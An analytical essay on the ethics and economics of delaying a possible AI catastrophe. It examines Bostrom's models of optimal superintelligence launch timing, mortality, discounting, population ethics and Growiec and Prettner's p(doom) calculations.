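Children born during a postponement would never have existed if the catastrophe had happened at the start. A girl born four years into a ten-year delay dies at six. A full life would have been better for her, but the delay did not take that from her, because the catastrophe was certain. So she has no obvious complaint against those who chose the delay, unless her six years were so bad that it would have been better not to live them.

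The philosopher Derek Parfit, who did much to develop the non-identity problem, concluded that the theory that solves it "will not take a person-affecting form" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If he is right, we cannot explain everything that matters about future generations by asking who is better or worse off. But the 80 billion life-years that a ten-year delay gives to people now alive would still count, because these people already exist and the delay makes them better off. The non-identity problem only affects what we should count in addition to those life-years.

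### The people who die in the later catastrophe

Postponement usually increases the number of people the catastrophe kills. A catastrophe now would kill 8.3 billion people. In ten years it would kill about 8.9 billion, of whom 7.6 billion are alive today and 1.3 billion would be born in the meantime. In fifty years it would kill about 10.2 billion, nearly two-thirds of them not yet born today.

It seems plain that the delay does not make things worse for people already alive, despite the higher death toll, because they die either way and live longer with the delay. The effect on children born during the delay is harder to assess, since they die only because the delay allowed them to be born.

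The difficulty remains if we count lost life-years instead of deaths. If the catastrophe happens now, the people alive today lose 372 billion life-years. If it happens ten years later, those still alive lose 292 billion, and children born during the delay, with about 71 years ahead of them on average, lose another 92 billion. The total is 384 billion, slightly more than before. Someone who wanted only to minimise the life-years lost to the catastrophe would therefore have to oppose a delay that gave nearly everyone alive another decade, but would support it if nobody had children during that time.

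This measure compares each child's life with a full one. That comparison rightly shows how terrible the catastrophe is for a six-year-old, but it is the wrong one for judging the delay, because without the delay she would never have lived at all. It counts the years she loses as a harm and ignores the six she lives. Lewis says that a view concerned with people who will necessarily exist would count the harm to everyone alive when extinction came in a hundred years. That is reasonable when the choice is whether to prevent extinction, because preventing it would give those people the rest of their lives. It does not follow that postponing extinction harms people by letting them be born before it happens.

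If the years lived by children born during the delay count, these children add about 6.5 billion life-years to the benefit of a ten-year delay, an average of about five years each. This assumes that a short childhood is good for the child who lives it, and many parents of children who died young would say that it was. A child's life might be worse if she spent her last months among terrified adults, which would be more likely if the date of the catastrophe were publicly known.

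### Bad lives and good lives

Many people who see no reason to create happy people still think there is a strong reason not to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this the asymmetry.

Karnofsky presents the dispute as a dialogue between utilitarian and non-utilitarian versions of himself. The utilitarian asks whether it would be valuable to prevent a horrible dystopia in a distant part of the galaxy, leaving nothing in its place. The non-utilitarian says yes, but also thinks that adding happy people is neutral. The utilitarian replies that every new life has some chance of being bad. If the bad outcomes count and the good ones do not, each new life is a bad prospect, and human extinction should be welcome because it would prevent all future misery. The non-utilitarian rejects that conclusion but struggles to say why it doesn't follow.

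The conclusion depends on how many future people there are. Karnofsky's example has 10^18, so the bad lives among them could easily outnumber everyone now alive. A ten-year postponement adds only 1.3 billion children, who live a total of 6.5 billion life-years before the catastrophe. If one in twenty of them has a bad life, and each year of it is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the asymmetry subtracts about 0.3 billion life-years from the 80 billion that people now alive gain. Even if all the children had bad lives, it would subtract only 6.5 billion. The asymmetry therefore doesn't make a ten-year postponement neutral or bad unless the children's lives are extremely bad.

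With much longer delays, the gain to people now alive levels off while the number of new lives keeps growing. On the same assumptions, each further year does more harm than good after about eighty years, when only about half a billion of today's people are left to benefit and about as many people born since have bad lives. The delay as a whole would become worse than no delay after more than seven centuries. These figures are very sensitive to the assumed share of bad lives, but some such point always exists if that share stays above zero and good new lives count for nothing.

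This result is awkward for the asymmetry. By 2110, billions of people born after 2026 would be alive. Nearly all of them would presumably want another year, and anyone deciding in 2110 would have to count them as existing people whose good lives matter. Yet a planner in 2026 who applied the asymmetry would prefer that 2110 never came. The asymmetry can avoid this if good new lives can offset bad ones but never count as a net benefit. On that version, the children born during a ten-year delay make no difference unless the bad in their lives outweighs the good in total, and a long delay never becomes bad merely because some of the lives in it are bad.

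### A new life and a death prevented

Under the total view, creating fifty happy years is as good as extending someone's life by fifty happy years. Karnofsky's utilitarian defends this with three imaginary populations. In world A, 5 billion people have lives that rate 8 out of 10. In world B, those people are at 8.1, and there are 5 billion more people at 7. In world C, all 10 billion are at 8. B seems better than A, because the original people are better off and the extra people have good lives. C seems better than B, because the worse-off half gains much more than the better-off half loses. So C should be better than A, and the only difference is that C has twice as many people.

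The non-utilitarian finds each step persuasive but not the conclusion, and offers a counterexample. If additional lives are good, then a world with 10^18 people in horrible suffering and enough other people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a world with 10^18 people who flourish. The utilitarian accepts this, partly because every alternative also has some implausible result. Population ethicists have proved impossibility theorems showing that several principles most people want to keep cannot all be true. The utilitarian also appeals to gratitude. If someone a thousand years ago had made sacrifices to save your ancestors, you might think your own existence was part of the good that person did.

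Karnofsky sympathises with both sides. He says arguments of this kind would lead him to spend some of a hypothetical $1 billion on reducing existential risk, but probably not most of it. That seems reasonable when an argument's steps are hard to fault but its conclusion is hard to accept. The gratitude argument is weaker than the three-populations argument, because a person can be glad to exist without thinking nonexistence would have been worse for them.

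A government considering a ten-year delay has little need to decide how much new lives count, because the delay is worth 80 billion life-years if they count for nothing and about 86 billion if they count in full. The question becomes important only for delays of several decades or more.

Even someone who counts only people alive now may have to give the children some weight, because existing people care about their families. In the replies on his paper, Bostrom agrees that people want their children to have happy lives and says this tends to favour waiting longer before launching superintelligence. He adds that people also want their parents to have happy lives, which favours a shorter wait. If catastrophe is certain, people who already have children have a further reason to want delay, because they want their children to live longer. People without children would have to decide during the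 added years whether to have a child who will probably not grow up.

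## When delay also postpones the benefits of AI

If an AI catastrophe is certain, a ten-year delay gives people now alive about 80 billion life-years, and they lose nothing by waiting. But if AI might instead go well, a delay also postpones benefits such as new cures, and some people would die waiting for them. Someone who cares only about people already alive could therefore oppose a delay, even if the risk of catastrophe were very high.

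Bostrom makes the most detailed argument of this kind in a working paper he circulated in February 2026, which is also the source of the simple model above. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's future safer. The new argument leaves out future generations, which the earlier one counted.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live only a few more months. An operation might kill the patient, but if it works, it gives them many healthy years. Such a patient could reasonably accept a large risk. They might also wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Opponents of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette goes home safe, whereas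 everyone now alive is going to die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day.

Bostrom is mainly thinking of medical benefits. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that everyone's chance of dying fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and stayed there. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 without superintelligence. He calls this estimate conservative because AI might also prevent many accidents and infections. But it is not conservative in every respect, since it assumes that everyone gets the treatment, and nobody has yet reversed ageing in a human.

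Suppose developers launch superintelligence today, with a probability p that it immediately kills everyone. If people have an average of 40 years left without AI and would have 1,400 if they survived the launch, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when p is below about 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold is 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if each year after the launch is also twice as good as a year now.

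These thresholds apply to the risk of extinction. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher. Several commenters replied that survival could be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If one in ten of the long futures were as bad as the others were good, the 97 percent threshold would fall only to 96 percent. But if half were that bad, the launch would have no expected benefit at any level of risk.

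### A wait that doesn't lower the risk

In Bostrom's model, everyone faces the same annual risk of death, m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If people wait t years and then launch at the same risk p as today, each person can expect to live

V(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p)/m₁

years. The part before the plus sign is the time people live during the wait, as in the simple model for a certain catastrophe. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, e^(−m₀t), multiplied by the expected years after it. An immediate launch gives (1 − p)/m₁ years, so the gain from waiting is

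V(t) − V(0) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) × (1/m₀ − (1 − p)/m₁)

The factor 1 − e^(−m₀t) is the share of people who die of ordinary causes during the wait, and it is always positive. Waiting therefore helps only if 1/m₀ is greater than (1 − p)/m₁, which means 1 − p must be below m₁/m₀. With Bostrom's figures, p must be above 97 percent, the same threshold as before. The threshold doesn't depend on the length of the wait, so if waiting one year is worthwhile, never launching is better still, and if it isn't, launching today is best.

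At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, an immediate launch gives each person an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting ten years reduces this by 239 years, to 881. At a 99 percent risk, the same wait raises expected life from 14 years to about 20. The table gives the change for other cases, including one in which people live another 100 years after a successful launch.

| Change in expected years per person from a ten-year wait | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
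|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | −285 | −239 | −146 | −53 | +6 |
| 100 years after success | −12 | −9 | −2 | +4 | +9 |
| 60 years after success | −4 | −2 | +2 | +6 | +9 |

The losses in the top row are huge because that row assumes huge medical benefits from AI. With more modest benefits, a ten-year wait makes a difference of only a few years either way, and it helps people at risk levels that some researchers consider realistic.

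An online debate about pausing AI centered on the same point. One participant argued that a pause would be worthwhile even if it only delayed an existential risk by five years, since people who would otherwise die in ten years would live half as long again. Another agreed that this would be true of an asteroid, which brings no benefits that a delay would postpone, but said that AI might produce life-extending medicine, which anyone with elderly relatives has a reason to want soon. A third replied that the answer also depends on how high the risk is. He said that if AI would kill 70 percent of people in expectation whenever it arrived, most people would want to put it off forever. He guessed that they would start to feel this way at somewhere between 5 and 20 percent expected deaths.

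That guess is far below 97 percent. In the formula, a threshold of 20 percent means that people value a successful launch as if it extended their remaining lives from 40 years to 50. A threshold of 5 percent means they value it as if it added only about two years. So either most people do not believe the 1,400-year figure, or they value extra centuries far less than the years they already expect. Bostrom's later models allow for the second possibility only to a limited extent.

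### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. All of these deaths count against a year's delay only if successful AI would have prevented every one of them. Even then, if there is a 20 percent risk that the AI would have killed these people anyway, the expected loss from a year's delay is about 50 million lives.

Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 83 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive. On a simple count of lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 20 percent risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

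New treatments would not reach everybody on the day of the launch because, as Bostrom notes, medical innovations need long trials and then time to spread around the world. This lag changes who would be harmed by a delay but does not remove the harm. If treatments arrived 15 years after a launch, the people who died because of a one-year delay would be those who die in the sixteenth year from now, instead of those who die in the first.

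Some commenters also disputed whether a government that delays AI harms the people who die in the meantime. One compared the government to a gunman who prevents a surgeon from operating. Another compared it to a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, whom nobody would accuse of killing the patients. A legally enforced pause is more like the gunman, because it stops people who are willing to do the work. But ordinary surgery does not endanger the rest of the world, and a government may stop a treatment that endangers bystanders. Bostrom mostly describes the deaths as a downside of waiting, which is enough for his argument.

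### When waiting makes AI safer

Few people want to wait without trying to make AI safer. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 percent, a one-year wait breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 18 percent. Even if waiting removed the risk completely, the longest wait worth accepting would be a little over nine years, because too many people would die during a longer one.

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes the same fraction g of the remaining risk every year. With r = −ln(1 − g), his formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

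p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and then launching. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19 percent. If it removes 50 percent a year, p* is about 3 percent, and the world gets there quickly. At 1 percent a year, p* is 69 percent, because waiting achieves so little that people do better to take the gamble while they are still alive. The longest waits are therefore best when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. With a 99 percent initial risk and 1 percent annual progress, the best wait is 35.5 years.

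One commenter worried that rerunning this calculation every year would put off the launch forever. That does not happen in the model, because the rule sets a level of risk rather than a number of years, and the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls. But it could happen in practice if the people in charge always belonged to a group young and healthy enough to prefer a later date, a possibility Bostrom mentions.

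*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. It concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Bostrom's rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the risk is 30 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. A self-interested developer would wait until it reached 19 percent. If someone then discovered a technique that cut the risk from 30 to 19 percent overnight, the developer would launch immediately, about four years earlier but at the same 19 percent risk.

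Bostrom then adds three complications: a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, a better quality of life after the launch, and diminishing value, which means that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table shows the waiting times he finds best when safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| Initial risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good after launch | And diminishing value |
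|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that make a launch attractive. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only 1.8 times as much as the 40 years without one, instead of 35 times. If there is no safety progress, the risk above which it is best never to launch falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. But if life would be much better after the launch, discounting can favour an earlier date, because an impatient person wants to reach that better life sooner.

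Bostrom models diminishing value with a standard function in which the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure he bases on studies of how people value additional years. A life 35 times as long then counts as about 14 times as good. Someone who valued life this way would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, as most people would. Without discounting, however, the function lowers the 97 percent threshold only to 93 percent. To bring the threshold down to 20 percent, a life 35 times as long would have to count as only a quarter better. The studies Bostrom relies on concern ordinary human lifespans, so applying them to a choice between death and fourteen centuries of life is a large extrapolation.

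### The death rate in the model is too high

Bostrom's constant mortality rate affects his results more than some of these refinements do. It implies more than 200 million deaths a year, or 2.5 percent of everyone alive, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 percent a year. The figures differ because the real population is fairly young. Most people will die decades from now, while the model spreads the same deaths evenly from the start.

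The error barely affects the choice between launching now and never launching. Under the life table used earlier, people live 45 more years on average, which puts the threshold at 96.8 percent instead of 97.1. But the error matters a lot for short delays. With an annual death rate of 0.8 percent, which allows for the aging of today's population, a one-year wait with no safety progress is worthwhile if the risk is above about 91 percent.

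Waiting at lower risks also does much less harm than in Bostrom's model, because far fewer people would die during the wait. The table below compares the two cases for a starting risk of 20 percent and 1,400 years of life after success.

| | Constant 2.5% death rate | Actual death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a ten-year wait with no safety progress | 239 years per person | About 80 years per person |
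| Risk at which a one-year wait breaks even | 18% | 19.4% |
| Risk at which a ten-year wait breaks even | None, even at zero | About 14% |
| Best wait if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 8 months | About 9 years |

The difference is most striking in the last row. With actual death rates, the same moral view and the same hopes for medicine support waiting until the risk has fallen to about 8 percent, instead of launching when it is 19 percent. The basic argument still holds, since a long enough delay without much safety progress is bad for people now alive. But Bostrom's conclusion that short waits are usually best depends partly on a death rate that is three times too high.

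Mortality might also change before a launch. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They might then prefer to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. Commenters complained that he models this possibility without estimating how likely it is, and that he leaves out cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). He replied that progress in either field would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait, but that anti-ageing research has been slow and few people have signed up for cryonics. If AI systems weaker than superintelligence could speed up anti-ageing research, far fewer people would die during a pause that permitted those systems.

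### Fast development and a short pause

The model so far assumes that developers could launch superintelligence at any time. In a more realistic model, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build AGI (artificial general intelligence) from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go faster during the pause, because researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years and to 2 percent a year after that.

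In Bostrom's scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk would be 50 percent if developers launched it today. On these assumptions, the risk falls to 39 percent by the time AGI exists, and the best pause is then 1.3 years, which cuts the risk nearly in half, to about 20 percent. The same time spent on safety before AGI exists, when the risk falls by 5 percent a year, would cut it by about 6 percent.

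If developers could also speed up the first stage, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Following it means accepting six more percentage points of extinction risk to launch five years sooner, which is a large increase given how few people die in five years. These results rely on the same 2.5 percent death rate.

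The numbers for safety progress are also guesses. Bostrom argues plausibly that researchers learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but nobody has measured progress of 70 percent a year. If progress is not that rapid, the world will have hurried through the earlier stage for nothing.

Safety tests could help developers decide when to launch. In another version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is and test it each time its risk falls by another 20 percent. Testing lets them launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In a scenario with AGI five years away and steady 10 percent progress before then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In other scenarios it shortens the pause. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge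 are willing to act on the results.

The plan also requires someone to be able to pause development. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, and the best pause in many of his scenarios is over a year. A pause longer than the lead would need agreement among competitors or governments.

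Government pauses carry their own dangers. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into secret military programmes, and a ban that some countries ignored could leave development to the least cooperative ones. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. A policy of racing towards AGI and stopping just before deployment could also fail, because developers might not stop.

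### Old and young, rich and poor

The effect of a delay varies widely from person to person, which an average does not show. According to the life table, about 2 percent of 30-year-olds and roughly 30 percent of 70-year-olds will die within ten years. If the risk stays at 20 percent, a 30-year-old loses about 12 expected years of life from a ten-year wait, and a 70-year-old loses more than 300. If safety work lowers the risk to 19 percent in that time, the 30-year-old gains slightly. The 70-year-old would lose from the wait even if it eliminated the risk.

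Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people cannot wait long, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom also argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age.

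Someone might instead think that dying at 20 is a tragedy and dying at 90 is not, because a person of 90 has already had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would significantly lengthen the best wait, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. He rejects the view because people's lack of enthusiasm for extreme old age may reflect illness and loneliness, which successful AI could remove. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

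This evidence shows that old people value their lives, but not that a 70-year-old's claim to another thousand years outweighs a child's claim to reach adulthood. A prioritarian could reasonably give most weight to people who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom offers a counterexample in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old merely for having lived less. But these two would have equally short lives without the drug, whereas a child killed by AI has a much shorter life than a 70-year-old who dies while AI is delayed.

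Bostrom thinks the effects of family ties roughly cancel out, because concern for children favours waiting and concern for parents favours hurrying.

### Objections to the moral premises

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to deny responsibility. Because Bostrom's paper considers only people already alive, he can present its conclusions as what one moral view implies, while readers may take them as advice to hurry. Haggstrom thinks researchers should answer for what they choose to publish first, particularly when the analysis that includes future generations may never appear. Commenters on the forum LessWrong similarly complained that the paper calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only if future people do not count.

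Bostrom replied to the commenters that the title refers to existing people and that philosophers routinely work out what a view implies without endorsing it. He said that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more complicated morality, and that governments already behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

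This is a fair defence of studying the question, but it leaves part of the objection unanswered. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether humanity goes extinct. Many existing people want humanity to continue, so a calculation that counts only the length and quality of their lives does not fully represent even their wishes.

Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would recognise their own preferences in the model. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject the whole idea rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. The surgery analogy supports him, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission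 however good the odds are. A defender of speed could answer that people who die during a delay did not consent to the delay either. But nobody normally needs permission to refrain from gambling with other people's lives.

Another critic cited a footnote in which Bostrom says p can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. The critic argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3 percent could have descendants, whereas extinction would leave nobody to have them.

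Bostrom answered that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up. It ignores diminishing value and the distribution of benefits, which is why he built the other models. He also said that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers match. A deal that is certain to kill most people also produces extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance of surviving beforehand.

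These replies explain why someone might judge the two deals differently, but they do not make the gamble attractive. The critic also pointed out that the models still leave large risks when the launch is better timed. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the basic model is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Each person can then expect to live another 774 years on average.

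A modest concern for future generations changes that result. If people would give up a tenth of those expected years to make human extinction less likely, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16 percent instead of 32.

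## How discounting changes the value of delay

Discounting gives the distant future less weight, whereas concern for future generations gives it more and so makes people willing to wait longer for safety. If a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, discounting makes postponing it look better relative to preventing it, because the years lost after the catastrophe count for little. Discounting also favoured waiting in Bostrom's model, for a similar reason.

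### The share of the future that a delay secures

Suppose every year has the same value, v, and a planner discounts later years at a constant rate r, so that a year t years from now counts as e^(−rt) times v. An endless future is then worth v/r. If everyone would otherwise die now, postponing extinction to year d secures this share of it:

1 − e^(−rd)

| Discount rate | Endless future is worth | 10-year delay secures | 50-year delay secures | 100-year delay secures |
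|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 of today's years | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% | 33 | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 7% | 14 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Delaying the catastrophe by a century is almost as good as preventing it if the discount rate is 3 percent a year, but at 0.2 percent more than four-fifths of the future's value is still lost.

A higher discount rate makes the delay itself less valuable. Ten more years are worth 9.9 of today's years at 0.2 percent and 8.6 at 3 percent. But the delay's share of the value of prevention rises, because everything after the delay loses value much faster than the delay does. The share stays the same if the catastrophe is still some way off. At 3 percent, postponing an extinction due in 20 years by another ten is worth 4.7 of today's years and preventing it is worth 18.3, so the delay still secures 26 percent of the value of prevention.

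If life keeps improving, a delay secures a smaller share of the future's value. When the value of a year grows at a constant rate g, r − g replaces r in the formula. With 3 percent discounting and 1 percent growth, a ten-year delay secures 18 percent instead of 26 percent. If value grows as fast as the planner discounts it, an endless future is infinitely valuable and any finite delay secures only a negligible share of it.

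The discount rates that governments use are usually too high for this formula, because they apply to money. As Mogensen explains in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the standard rule adds pure time preference to an allowance for economic growth. The allowance exists because an extra dollar does less good for people who are already rich, and later generations will probably be richer. That is a sensible reason to discount a later dollar but not a later year of life, because a year in a richer society is presumably worth at least as much to the person living it as a year today.

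### Why a hazard works like a discount rate

The earlier formula for a constant hazard, v/h, has the same form as v/r because the falling chance of survival reduces the value of later years exactly as a discount rate does. With both a hazard h and a pure time preference r, the future is worth v/(r + h). A policy that makes the world safer lowers h but does not change r.

Two well-known discount rates from climate economics have different justifications. Mogensen reports that Nicholas Stern's 0.1 percent is purely an allowance for the chance of extinction, while William Nordhaus's 1.5 percent is a pure time preference. If humanity became permanently safe from extinction, Stern would no longer have a reason to discount later wellbeing, but Nordhaus would still discount it.

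Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, argues that if distant effects are less likely, we should adjust for their probability, not their date. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting wellbeing to allow for outcomes that a model leaves out. That seems reasonable for a danger the policy does not affect, such as an asteroid. It would be a mistake for the danger from AI when evaluating a pause on AI, because the planner would be applying the same hazard with and without the pause.

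Pure time preference also changes the earlier result that ten years without any hazard add ten years of value. With a 2 percent hazard and a 3 percent time preference, the future is worth 20 of today's years, and a ten-year pause raises this to 23.5. The gain is only 3.5 years because the pause delays a catastrophe that would, on average, have come 50 years from now, and by then the extra years count for little. The gain now also depends on the hazard, rising to 7.5 years if the hazard is 20 percent and falling to about 0.3 if it is 0.1 percent. A planner who discounts the future therefore has much more reason to pause when the catastrophe is likely to come soon.

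### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

Most moral philosophers think the rate of pure time preference should be zero. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the dispute. The basic argument for zero is that, impartially, curing a headache is worth the same whichever year it happens in. Another argument uses the case of a woman who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and nobody else would be affected. It seems better for her to live later, but a positive rate can imply the opposite.

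If we extend the discount rate backwards into the past, deaths long ago were worse than deaths today, which is absurd. If we apply it only to the future, our judgements change as time passes. Greaves gives the example of Ben, who discounts only his future pleasures, by 60 percent a day. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he regrets the choice, as he could have predicted on Monday.

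A government that discounts at 3 percent would be in Ben's position. In 2026 it would judge that postponing extinction to 2126 preserved 95 percent of the future's value, but its successors in 2126, using the same rate, would judge that they were about to lose all of it. Greaves notes that foreseeable regret is less serious than making a plan one expects to abandon. But it is hard to see why the 2026 judgement should have more authority than the 2126 judgement of the people about to die.

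The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive discount rate by arguing that morality allows people to favour those close to them. He also calculated that, under plausible conditions, a zero rate would require the present generation to save more than two-thirds of its income for people who will be richer anyway. This is a strong objection to demanding so much saving, but it isn't clearly a reason to discount later wellbeing. Greaves reports critics' reply that later wellbeing can be just as valuable even if nobody has a duty to maximise it. Others avoid the extreme savings rate by assuming that extra consumption matters less to rich people than Arrow supposed.

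Some economists discount because an infinite future would otherwise have no finite total value, which would make many policies impossible to rank. The economist Partha Dasgupta replies that any positive rate solves this problem, however small. Even a billionth of a percent would be enough, and at that rate a ten-year delay secures almost none of the future's value.

A last argument for discounting is that people discount the future, and a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. But preferring a holiday this year to one next year does not imply believing that a child's death matters less if it happens in 2080.

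Mogensen defends discounting by appealing to kinship. The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, and common sense allows us to care less about people who are more distantly related to us. Parfit argued that such ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen disagrees, since most people think it worse to turn a runaway trolley towards one's own child than towards a stranger.

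Mogensen also considers the objection that most future people are not our relatives. Suppose two mothers can save exactly two of three drowning people: one child of each mother, and a stranger. Neither mother has any special reason to save the other's child, yet together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, he suggests, everyone alive today may together have special reasons to care about the next generation. This idea would apply naturally to a decision about human extinction, which affects everyone's children.

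But kinship cannot justify a constant rate. Mogensen accepts Parfit's point that our distant descendants should not count for less than strangers living now. After 500 years at Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, one person alive today would count for as much as 1,710 descendants, and few people would sacrifice 1,710 living strangers for a relative. The weight we give descendants must therefore stop falling. Suppose nine-tenths of the initial weight is a bonus for kinship that fades at 3 percent a year, and the other tenth is what we owe to anyone. A ten-year delay then secures about 7 percent of the value of a thousand-year future and less than 0.01 percent of the value of a million-year one. At a constant 3 percent rate, it would secure about 26 percent of either.

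Kinship is also no reason to discount the later years of people already alive, who receive most of the benefit of a short delay. For comparing a delay with lasting safety, the case for a zero or very low discount rate seems stronger. The arguments for a higher rate justify some extra concern for people close to us and some limit on sacrifice, but they do not show that people in 2126 should count for a twentieth as much as people today.

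### How late extinction must come for a planner to accept it

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares two worlds. In one, nobody builds transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year forever, and AI never threatens anyone. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows much faster, perhaps by 30 percent a year, but everyone is certain to die in year T, and only that date varies. A planner maximizing total discounted wellbeing accepts the AI only if T is late enough.

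The planner measures wellbeing with a standard function,

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level and θ is risk aversion. A higher θ means that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. When θ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of C. The table gives the earliest acceptable date of extinction, in years after the AI takeover, with 30 percent growth.

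| Risk aversion (θ) | 0.2% discount rate | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Never accepts | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 267 | 85 | 42 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 3,567 | 613 | 196 | 118 |
| 2 | 6,551 | 1,186 | 379 | 225 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, a planner with low risk aversion would accept the end of humanity in 20 years in return for the boom. If risk aversion (θ) is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept only if the end came at least 196 years after the takeover. Without discounting, the planner would never accept the trade.

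The results change so much with θ because wellbeing has an upper limit when θ is above 1. When θ is 1, wellbeing is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, and at 30 percent growth consumption doubles about every two years. When θ is 1.5, wellbeing cannot exceed 2, and in Growiec and Prettner's calculations people today are already at 99.5 percent of that limit. Even an endless boom without any danger would therefore be worth only about 0.28 percent more than ordinary growth, and the planner accepts extinction only if it destroys an equally small part of the future's value. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up e^(−0.03 × 196), or about 0.28 percent, of an endless future's value.

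The same percentage is the highest chance of immediate extinction that this planner would accept. Growiec and Prettner once give it as 0.0028 percent, but the correct figure is 0.28 percent, which they use in their later discussion and which matches the probability of 0.0028 in their table.

They also consider an AI that starts out safe but might cause extinction 50 years later because nobody can correct its goals. The planner would accept a 1.2 percent chance of this, over four times the tolerable chance of immediate extinction. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the tolerable chance is about 0.08 percent whether extinction would come immediately or 50 years later.

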